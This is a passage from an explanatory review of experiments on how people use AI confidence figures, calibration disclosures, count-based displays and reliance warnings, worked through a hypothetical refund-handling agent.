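The data don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right times, or how many errors they let through. Experienced users probably also differ from people who give up on an agent early, for example in the kind of work they do. The users had no running accuracy display, so the study can only show how people act on their own impressions.

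Those impressions can be badly wrong, as METR found in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

The trial measured speed, which people may judge less well than whether a result is right. Its early-2025 tools are also long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The gap between people's impressions and the measurements probably still applies, because the participants were experts doing familiar work and weeks of experience did not correct their belief.

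A display of the agent's own record might not have corrected it either. To find out that AI was slowing them down, the developers needed to know how long similar tasks took without it, and the random draw supplied that comparison. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR had trouble getting the comparison because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI. The refunds manager could run into the same problem once the agent handles every claim. She would still see its 74%, but she would have no recent staff figure to compare it with.

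## Does showing confidence and its calibration improve decisions?

Showing people an AI's confidence usually helps when that confidence predicts success well, and can do harm when it doesn't. Telling people that an AI is overconfident has made them follow it less, even when it is right. In one experiment, people learned to correct for overconfidence on their own, but they were given the answer after every task, and the confidence figures were far more informative than the refund agent's.

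### Confidence compared with an overall figure

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

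Pilots who saw the system's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The pilots who knew only the overall reliability were in a similar position to a refunds manager who sees only the 74%, so this is good evidence that showing confidence as well can help. But the pilots could watch the confidence change while they could still act, whereas the manager gets a single figure for a claim the agent has already settled.

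A 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had a more mixed result. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports that participants were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. This was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the AI. Nizri and colleagues note that the result also depends on whether the person knows enough that the AI doesn't. If the refund agent reports 55% confidence because a receipt is illegible, the warning is little help to a clerk who can't read the receipt either.

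Whether showing confidence helps may also depend on which AI it comes from. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people sort blurry images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". Each person worked with one of three image classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Some people saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

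| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as good | No clear effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

These effects on accuracy are small. If people would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the display would raise that to about 82% with the best classifier and lower it to about 75% with the worst.

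With the best classifier, people who saw confidence switched less often and were right more often, so they had become more selective. With the worst classifier, they switched more often and were right less often. This classifier was also the worst calibrated of the three, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence misled people, but they couldn't separate the effects of poor calibration and low accuracy.

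*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an interface for high-stakes decisions. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance on it, so they followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Neither visual explanations nor asking people to reflect on their own confidence made a significant difference.

### What misleading confidence does

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the answer, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

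Everyone in the study worked with the same AI, so it didn't compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. In the study, a single answer counts as "calibrated" if it is right and has high confidence, or is wrong and has low confidence. By this definition, every error made at 80% confidence would probably count as miscalibrated, even if the agent were right on 80% of such answers. The study therefore tests discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones) at least as much as calibration.

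It does show how strongly people follow the AI's stated confidence. The confidence label matched whether the answer was right in eight puzzles, was misleading in seven, and was medium in the other five, so overall the labels were almost no help in telling which answers were right. Yet people who had first answered wrongly mostly accepted correct advice labelled high confidence and mostly rejected correct advice labelled low confidence.

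A few confident errors can also do lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game with 60 questions about invented facts, so that nobody could know the answers. People saw an AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the AI had been right.

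One group saw the AI answer questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with 70% to 100% confidence. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw such errors. After the errors, it earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the other group. Five right answers given with very low confidence damaged trust less, but still cut earnings to 4.2 cents per question.

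In a further test, people who had seen five confident errors eventually judged when the AI was right about as well as the others did, but they still bet less. Their caution cost them money, because the AI's confidence had become an excellent guide again. Outside the planted errors, it never exceeded 55% for a wrong answer. By contrast, a manager has good reason to become wary of the refund agent's high confidence figures, because it made 30 errors at 95% confidence in 500 claims, or about one every 17 claims.

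### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

The closest test of disclosing an AI's calibration is a pair of online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and were right about 65% of the time on their own. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, then gave a final answer. After ten practice photographs, they judged another 30 without learning the results.

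The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Confidence minus accuracy was therefore −10, 0 or +10 percentage points, compared with +8 for the refund agent.

In the first experiment, nobody told participants about the gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. Only about 27% of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised this, fewer than the one-third expected from guessing among the three options. Participants seem to have assumed that the confidence figures were accurate. They accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one, and in both cases they gained less from its help.

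In the second experiment, before seeing the practice photographs, participants read that their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", with a short explanation. During practice they also learned the correct answers, and afterwards they saw the AI's accuracy and their own. About 75% now recognised miscalibration, but their decisions did not improve.

| With disclosure | Underconfident AI | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
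|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| When the AI was right, people switched to its answer | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| When the AI was wrong, people switched to its answer | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

(The switching rates are low partly because people often had the same answer as the AI already.)

For the overconfident AI, disclosure made people less likely to switch to wrong answers, but also less likely to switch to right ones. Switches to right answers fell from 27% to 20%, or about one and a half fewer good corrections in 30 photographs. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly with and without disclosure. But with about 42 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a change of two or three points. For the underconfident AI, disclosure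 made no significant difference to anything people did.

People who learned that the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy also came to doubt its answers, even though it was equally accurate in every group. The researchers suggest that people may judge a machine as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill.

The wording of the disclosure may also have contributed. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example of an overconfident AI was one that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have estimated its accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone, and would have had good reason to ignore it. But this can't explain why people with the underconfident AI, who were told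 it was more accurate than its confidence suggested, still followed it less than people followed the well-calibrated AI.

People received the disclosure and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The feedback itself probably didn't cause the distrust, since people with the well-calibrated AI also got it and used the AI's advice more. The comparison with and without disclosure is also weaker than the comparison between AIs, because the two conditions come from separate experiments and people weren't randomly assigned to see the disclosure.

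People did best with the AI whose confidence matched its accuracy on average, whether or not anyone told them that it did. For the refunds manager, labeling the agent overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for showing more accurate confidence figures.

### Learning the correction from experience

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had more success with feedback alone. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so people could only go by the AI's confidence.

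The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to success. In the overconfident group, for example, the best rule was to accept answers only above 75%. In the reversed group, low confidence meant that the AI was probably right. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly:

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
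|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people dealt with an overconfident or underconfident AI as well as they did with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the AI's confidence c into the accuracy v that a person perceives:

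log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is the weight they give its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w slightly to reduce the error between the perceived accuracy and the outcome. In the overconfident group, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9.

This has the same form as Platt scaling, so people were in effect recalibrating in their heads. A manager could correct the refund agent's figures this way with b = 0 and w = 0.6, equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1.67.

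The manager would find this much harder to learn than the participants did, because their AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.65 for the refund agent. In 50 claims, the refund agent reports 95% confidence about 20 times and gets about three of those wrong. A perfectly calibrated agent would get one wrong on average, but would get three or more wrong about 8% of the time. The manager could therefore learn little about overconfidence at that level from 50 claims, even if she saw every outcome immediately.

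In the reversed group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. Fewer than 15% failed in the other groups. Those who failed mostly came to ignore the AI's confidence rather than read it backwards. If an agent's calibration plot slopes downwards, it would be safer to have software convert the confidence figures than to expect staff to do it.

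A calibration plot could spare people much of this learning. It summarizes 500 outcomes, more than anyone could remember, and shows how large the error is at each level of confidence, which the label "overconfident" does not. But a literature search found no published trial in which people used an actual calibration plot to decide when to rely on an AI, though it may have missed one. The plot's benefits in the refund example are calculated, and nobody appears to have tested whether managers would read the plot well enough to get them.

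### Correcting the figure before people see it

Recalibration saves users from having to adjust for miscalibrated confidence themselves, but it may not change what they do. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each person saw 20 cases. In the rain task, people rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they first rated how likely they would be to approve the loan, then saw the prediction and could revise their rating.

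The study measured the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings. The correlation was slightly higher with recalibrated predictions than with the originals for rain and slightly lower for loans, but neither difference was significant. People's stated trust didn't differ significantly either.

Correlation is not a sensitive test of calibration. The study recalibrated forecasts with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two forecasts, so a person who is more willing to cancel when the forecast is higher would show a similar correlation with the original and recalibrated forecasts. Recalibration should mainly affect the forecast level at which people start cancelling, and whether that level is the right one. The study doesn't report either.

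Nizri and colleagues then added a correction for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory turns a stated probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They set γ to 0.71, an estimate for American respondents from an international survey. Their correction inverts the formula so that people perceive the calibrated number. In both tasks, the link between predictions and ratings was significantly stronger with this correction than with recalibration alone.

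Applied to the refund agent, the formula gives a surprising result:

| Stated confidence | Perceived probability | Agent's actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49% | 60% |
| 65% | 56% | 60% |
| 75% | 64% | 65% |
| 85% | 73% | 75% |
| 95% | 86% | 85% |

At the top three levels, the manager would underread the agent's stated confidence by almost exactly as much as the agent overstates it. This match is a coincidence of the invented figures, but it shows how recalibration could backfire. Suppose she again skips checks at a perceived confidence of 80%. If the display corrects 95% to 85%, she might perceive 73% and check 200 claims that weren't worth checking. The display would have to show about 94% for her to act as if the figure were 85%.

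The evidence isn't strong enough to justify showing her that. People may not perceive an AI's confidence the way they perceive the odds of a gamble. Li and Steyvers's estimates of how people read confidence before any feedback imply that the average newcomer would take 95% to mean about 93%, not 86%. People also varied widely. And Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the predictions, not whether they made better decisions. With a bad forecaster, following more closely would be a mistake. (Deliberately inflated confidence raises further questions, which the next section covers.)

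### The person's own confidence

A clerk who reviews an agent's decision weighs both the agent's confidence and her own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's. An overconfident agent might therefore make its reviewers more confident in themselves too. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of improving the calibration of people's confidence in themselves. They found that better-calibrated people performed better with an AI and relied on it more rationally in some respects.

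Even perfectly calibrated AI confidence can be hard for people to combine with their own. Suppose the agent and the clerk both grow more confident when a receipt looks neat, and forged receipts look very neat. When the agent is 85% confident that a refund is due and the clerk is unsure, the refund might be due 80% of the time. When the agent is 95% confident and the clerk is also sure, it might be due only 70% of the time, because this group contains most of the forgeries. The agent can still be calibrated over all its claims, but a clerk who sensibly trusts a result more when both are more confident would put more trust in the less accurate results.

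In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) use "alignment" to mean that this problem doesn't occur. They measure misalignment by the largest drop in the true probability when neither the person's confidence nor the AI's goes down, which is ten points in the refund example.

The researchers tested the effect of alignment with a card game and 703 people. In each round, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the picked card, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. The AI's confidence was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too many red cards when the pile had fewer red ones than the AI's figure implied,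 and too many black cards when it had more. So their own impression was least reliable when they could have used it to correct the AI's figure.

Among players who began with the worse guess, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the AI in the least aligned group had the lowest measured ECE (0.04, against 0.06 and 0.09), so choosing the most useful AI by ECE alone would have led to the wrong choice.

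Those groups saw different cards, however, so the 15 points may partly reflect how misleading the cards were. A comparison with a fourth group avoids this problem. That group saw the same kind of misleading cards, but the researchers used rounds played by 302 other people to adjust the AI's confidence so that it was calibrated at each level of the players' own confidence. The adjustment reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of better final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for a gain was strong for players who had started with the better guess and weak for the others.

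The retailer could try something similar by asking clerks to record their own confidence before they see the agent's. That would add time to every claim, which a gain of two points might not justify.

### Quiz teams with AI agents

Most of these experiments used simulated advisers or simple classifiers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players working with real AI agents in two tournaments. The 16 agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Teams chose two agents for each game and knew them only by nicknames.

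On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. A team that didn't trust an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. The choice to mute an agent is close to the manager's decision to hand over a type of claim, because the team had to decide before seeing the agent's answer. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether teams muted an agent. Teams had to keep track of accuracy themselves because nobody gave them a running tally.

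The teams were fairly good at deciding when to mute their agents. Eight of the nine scored more points than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout, and the teams got 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. A running accuracy display might have helped teams time their muting, although early in a 20-question game it would have been based on very few answers. One team muted an agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

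On other questions, teams gave their own answer, then saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and agreed on a final answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions when they revised an answer:

| Reason | Share of decisions | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
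| Confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |

Teams seldom cited confidence, and when they did, they were right about half the time. That figure comes from few decisions, and teams may have used the scores only when they had no better evidence. The tournaments were also observational, so they can't show what would have happened without the scores.

However, when the people and the agents disagreed, picking the answer with the highest confidence was barely better than chance. Different developers had built the agents, and their confidence scores weren't comparable. On one question, an agent with 93% confidence answered "carbon" after an arithmetic slip, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87% confidence. A retailer that buys refund agents from two vendors would have the same problem, and would need to recalibrate each agent's scores against its own record before comparing them.

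## Does the form of the display matter?

Wording and layout clearly affect how well people understand performance figures, but there is less evidence that they affect how well people make decisions. One small study supports showing counts rather than percentages, and one drone simulation supports showing warnings only when the user seems to be relying on the machine too much. Neither involved an agent that completes whole tasks.

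### Do people understand the figures?

Many performance displays include a confusion matrix, a table that sorts results by what the system decided and what the right decision was. Suppose all of the refund agent's 130 errors were refunds it wrongly paid or wrongly refused:

| | Refund was due | Refund was not due |
|---|---|---|
| Agent paid | 250 | 80 |
| Agent refused | 50 | 120 |

Data scientists call the 80 wrong payments false positives and the 50 wrong refusals false negatives. Shen, Jin and colleagues asked 102 people to read a standard confusion matrix for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend (*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, 2020). Nearly all (98%) had trouble with the terms, and about half were unsure in which direction to read the table. The direction matters for refunds too, because the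 80 wrong payments are 24% of the 330 refunds the agent paid but 40% of the 200 claims it should have refused.

The researchers then showed each of 483 people one of five versions of the display. Four versions replaced the technical terms with descriptions such as "labeled high risk". Each person answered 11 questions. For the easiest, they had to find a number in the display, and for the hardest, they had to say how the software would probably label a new defendant.

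| Version | Average correct answers out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Standard table, technical terms | 6.65 |
| Same table, plain labels | 8.18 |
| Tree diagram, plain labels | 8.20 |
| Bar chart, plain labels | 8.57 |
| Flow chart, plain labels | 8.91 |

Plain labels made the largest difference. Among the redesigned layouts, only the flow chart did significantly better overall than the plain-labelled table, yet people didn't rate it as easier to understand. A retailer that only asks staff which layout they prefer may pick the wrong one. Participants didn't use the figures to make decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether better understanding leads to better reliance.

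People may also read a figure correctly and still struggle to apply it. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, watched 18 people use tables, bar charts or ROC curves, which plot one error rate against another. Participants answered factual questions, such as which setting produced the most false positives, and practical ones, such as which setting would suit a job like detecting cancer cells. Both sets of questions had the same data and right answers, but people spent considerable effort connecting the technical terms to the job. Participants without training in mathematics or computing were also overconfident when they used tables. These findings are tentative and need follow-up because the study had only two people for each combination of display and expertise.

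There also seems to be no published test of how well lay people, clinicians or analysts read calibration plots. The closest evidence comes from interviews for *Calibrate* (2022), a tool for exploring such plots. One expert mistook steps in a calibration curve for important changes in calibration, but the steps came from the method used to draw the curve. The same expert found a smooth curve much more intuitive. Readers might make the same mistake with CORP diagrams, which have flat stretches and jumps. Bröcker and Smith also describe reliability diagrams as hard to interpret by eye.

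Medical training doesn't guarantee the ability to read these figures. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians said in interviews that an overall discrimination score means little to them without context. Clinicians and AI experts both thought that counts of false positives and false negatives would be more familiar. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, researchers have mostly studied health professionals' willingness to use AI, and seldom their ability to evaluate its performance.

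### Percentages or counts

Psychologists often recommend stating probabilities as counts, for example "8 of 10 such cases" instead of "80%". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 50 people who judged whether 15 photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. People gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs, while people's first answers were right 53% of the time.

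One group saw no confidence figure. The others saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, or its calibrated confidence as either a percentage or counts. Only people who saw counts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. The researchers found no link between confidence and switching with either percentage, so calibration alone was not enough. But calibration lowered the average confidence only from 88% to 80%, and a larger correction might have had more effect.

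Counts also made people less sure of mistakes they shared with the AI. When a person and the AI had given the same wrong answer, confidence fell by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw counts, but rose by 13 points among those who saw no figure and by 10 among those who saw the raw percentage.

No format kept people from accepting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had first disagreed with it switched to its answer 44% of the time with no figure, 50% with raw percentages, 61% with calibrated percentages and 57% with counts. These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's raw confidence was 94% in one of its three errors and 82% in another, so people who followed it closely would often have accepted the wrong answer, however clearly the confidence was displayed.

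The result for counts needs repeating with more people. Each group had only about 13 members, who each made several decisions, so the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions suggests. Cao and colleagues also point out that an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which confidence affected trust but didn't improve joint decisions, had used a frequency format.

Their wording could probably be simpler. For a case with 72% confidence, people read that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. A hurried reader might remember 51 out of 100. For a claim on which the refund agent reports 95% confidence, the display could instead use the agent's own record:

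> The agent was this sure about 200 earlier claims. It got 170 right and 30 wrong.

A count such as "30 of 50 were right" corrects for the agent's overconfidence without asking the manager to subtract ten points from its stated confidence. It also shows how much evidence there is, whereas "60%" could mean 30 of 50 or 300 of 500. Error bars show the uncertainty more precisely, but staff would have to learn to read them.

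The phrase "claims like this one" would be riskier, because a clerk reviewing a claim for a damaged vase might think it means other claims for damaged goods. The count covers claims of any type that the agent gave the same confidence. If the agent does worse on damaged goods than on late parcels, as in the earlier example, the clerk would trust it too much.

### Explaining accuracy with analogies

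Gaole He and colleagues tried to make a stated accuracy of 75% easier to grasp. In their main experiment, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loans, first alone and then after seeing a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw the accuracy figure. A third group saw the figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid.

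The analogies did not significantly change how people relied on the system, even among people who were less comfortable with numbers. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several domains, gave the same result. Successful analogies slightly improved some ratings of trust but did not improve people's decisions.

He and colleagues think that people relied on the system too little because they overrated their own ability to judge loans. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice were right only 43% of the time, so most participants probably had good reason to follow a system that was 75% accurate. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the results and earlier research, and they leave it for further study.

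Like the percentage, an analogy can't show which loans the system got wrong. A statistical model had classified six of the ten loans people saw correctly and four incorrectly. If the advice came from that model, people who always followed it would have been right on only 60% of those loans.

If people do overrate themselves, a clerk who ignores the refund agent needs to see her own success rate next to the agent's 74%, rather than a comparison with the weather. Yin and colleagues showed both figures on their feedback screen but didn't test the effect of adding the person's own score.

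### Always visible, or only when needed?

People can easily stop noticing a display that is always visible. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested whether a well-timed warning could help. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy dropped to 50%, below the 75% participants had been told to expect from their own inspections.

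An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability, and four of the five groups could also receive a warning. The software decided when to give one as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, compare the drone's current accuracy with a person's expected accuracy.
2. If the drone is less accurate and the participant chooses it anyway, record a case of overtrust.
3. If the participant also did this at either of the previous two checkpoints, show the warning.

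The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

Without warnings, people inspected 15% of checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. They could see the storm and the lower reliability figure, but mostly kept using the drone. With the written message, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The other three warnings raised it to between 37% and 42%.

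How much the warnings improved the results is less clear. In the storm, the group with the written message was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The written message did significantly improve a separate measure of how well people told potholes from clear road. The results exclude 78 of the 194 people who started, because they ran out of time.

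Every group had the reliability indicator, so the experiment compares an indicator alone with an indicator plus warnings and can't show whether the indicator is unnecessary. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that their result differs from McGuirl and Sarter's, whose pilots benefited from seeing continually updated confidence. They suggest that their own participants may have needed more time to learn what the indicator meant for the drone's performance.

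The timing of a warning may matter as much as its wording. In the University of Western Australia study, telling people to take their time and check the display did not improve their decisions. The drone message was hardly more specific, but it appeared right after a particular choice that had an obvious alternative.

For refunds, the software could warn the manager when she repeatedly accepts claims that would be worth checking. If a check costs $6 and an error costs $30, those are the 300 claims with confidence of 85% or below. The agent got 200 of these right, so two out of three checks would find nothing wrong. Checking would still save money, because each check would prevent an average of $10 in errors, but a manager who notices only the checks that find nothing may start to ignore the warnings. "One in three of these claims is wrong" would prepare her better than "This choice might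 not be a good idea."

The software would also need to detect when the agent is likely to be wrong. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's accuracy themselves, but the retailer has to estimate its agent's accuracy from labels that may be weeks old. They also tested only overtrust, so it remains unknown whether a similar message would persuade a manager to stop checking claims that don't need checking.

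Later systems are more selective about when they show confidence cues. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one, Pred-RC, that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses those predictions to decide whether to show the cue. Constantly monitoring such cues can add to people's workload, according to the same paper.

In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), fighter pilots raised a similar concern about a display for aircraft that fly themselves in a dogfight. Some wanted one indicator to appear only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Taylor also found that the display had to update more slowly than the software, which reassessed the situation several times a second. A running accuracy figure can also change too abruptly. With an exponentially weighted average at λ = 0.2, a single wrong refund would lower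 the displayed accuracy from 74% to 59%.

### Should a display exaggerate confidence?

If people give good advice too little weight, a display could compensate by overstating the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that this can improve people's final answers. Their participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level. The advice came from averaging earlier participants' answers and was roughly calibrated.

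The researchers first used data from 246 people to model how people respond to advice. About half the time, people didn't change their response at all. The researchers then searched for the adjustment to the advice that would most improve the final answers in this model. For advice with confidence c, the adjusted log-odds are:

new log-odds = α × log(c / (1 − c)) + β

A larger α makes displayed confidence rise faster, and β sets its minimum, which is 73% when β = 1. The adjustment never changes which answer the AI recommends.

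In new experiments, people who saw inflated confidence figures improved more on nearly all the tasks than people who saw the original figures. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant when the American and British results were combined.

The advice was right on about 90% of paintings, compared with 64% for people on their own, and the gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. Inflated confidence makes people follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is much more accurate than they are. In the earlier experiments with city photographs, the AI was only slightly more accurate than people, and overconfidence made its help less useful.

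Inflating the figures would hurt a user who already takes them at face value. Suppose the retailer recalibrates the refund agent's confidence and then inflates it with α = 1 and β = 1. The lowest figure, 60%, would become just over 80%. The manager, who skips checks above 80%, would check nothing and pay $3,900 for errors, compared with $2,700 if the recalibrated figures were left alone.

One objection to inflated figures is that they deceive the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people, and say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. But they also compare it to a nudge, and argue that it could work in practice with an accurate enough model of how people use advice. Nizri and colleagues' correction for perceived probability is open to the same objection, because it also shows people a number that differs from the best estimate. A defender could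 reply that the person's resulting belief is what matters, and that an adjusted number may make that belief more accurate. But choosing the right adjustment would require knowing how each person reads probabilities, and people vary widely.

The effect may also disappear once people learn which answers were right. Participants in the inflation experiments knew the advice was about 80% accurate overall but never learned whether a particular answer was right. When participants got feedback after every trial, those in Li and Steyvers's study learned to correct for overconfidence, and those in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study stayed wary after a few confident errors.

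The refunds manager would have plenty of chances to notice the inflation. The display would show a 94% success rate for the 200 claims when the true rate was 85%, so she would expect about 12 errors but find 30. An accurate calibration plot on the same screen would reveal the exaggeration immediately. Inflation is therefore most likely to last where users can't check the results, which is also where it could do the most harm if the agent got worse.

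Vodrahalli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer clear decision boundaries. A display could provide one by adding a recommendation to accept or check the result, without changing any numbers.

### A display for the refund agent

The table separates what researchers have tested from what is inference when applied to an agent.

| Design choice | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
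|---|---|---|
| Plain labels, such as "paid but not due" | They improved understanding in an experiment with 483 people | That staff will make better decisions |
| Counts instead of percentages | In a study of 50 people, switching followed confidence only with counts | That counts from the agent's own record work as well |
| Staff accuracy next to the agent's | A feedback screen showed both, but nobody tested the effect of adding the person's score | That it corrects people who overrate themselves |
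| A warning after repeated risky choices | It increased manual checks in a drone simulation | That it works for refunds, and keeps working after many fruitless checks |
| Calibrated confidence, not inflated | Inflation helped when advice was much better than people and they got no feedback | That honest figures lead to better decisions over months of use |
| A recommendation to accept or check | No direct test in these studies | That it helps people act on an honest figure |
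| A smoothed running accuracy | Only practical experience with a pilot display | That sudden jumps would mislead a manager |

The calibration plot probably belongs on a separate page for whoever sets the rules for checking. That person can take time to study the error bars and the results for each type of claim. A clerk who has to decide about one refund needs less, perhaps only this:

> The agent refused a refund on claim 501. A wrong decision would cost about $30. The agent was equally sure about 200 earlier claims, of which it got 170 right and 30 wrong. The suggestion is to accept this decision without checking it.
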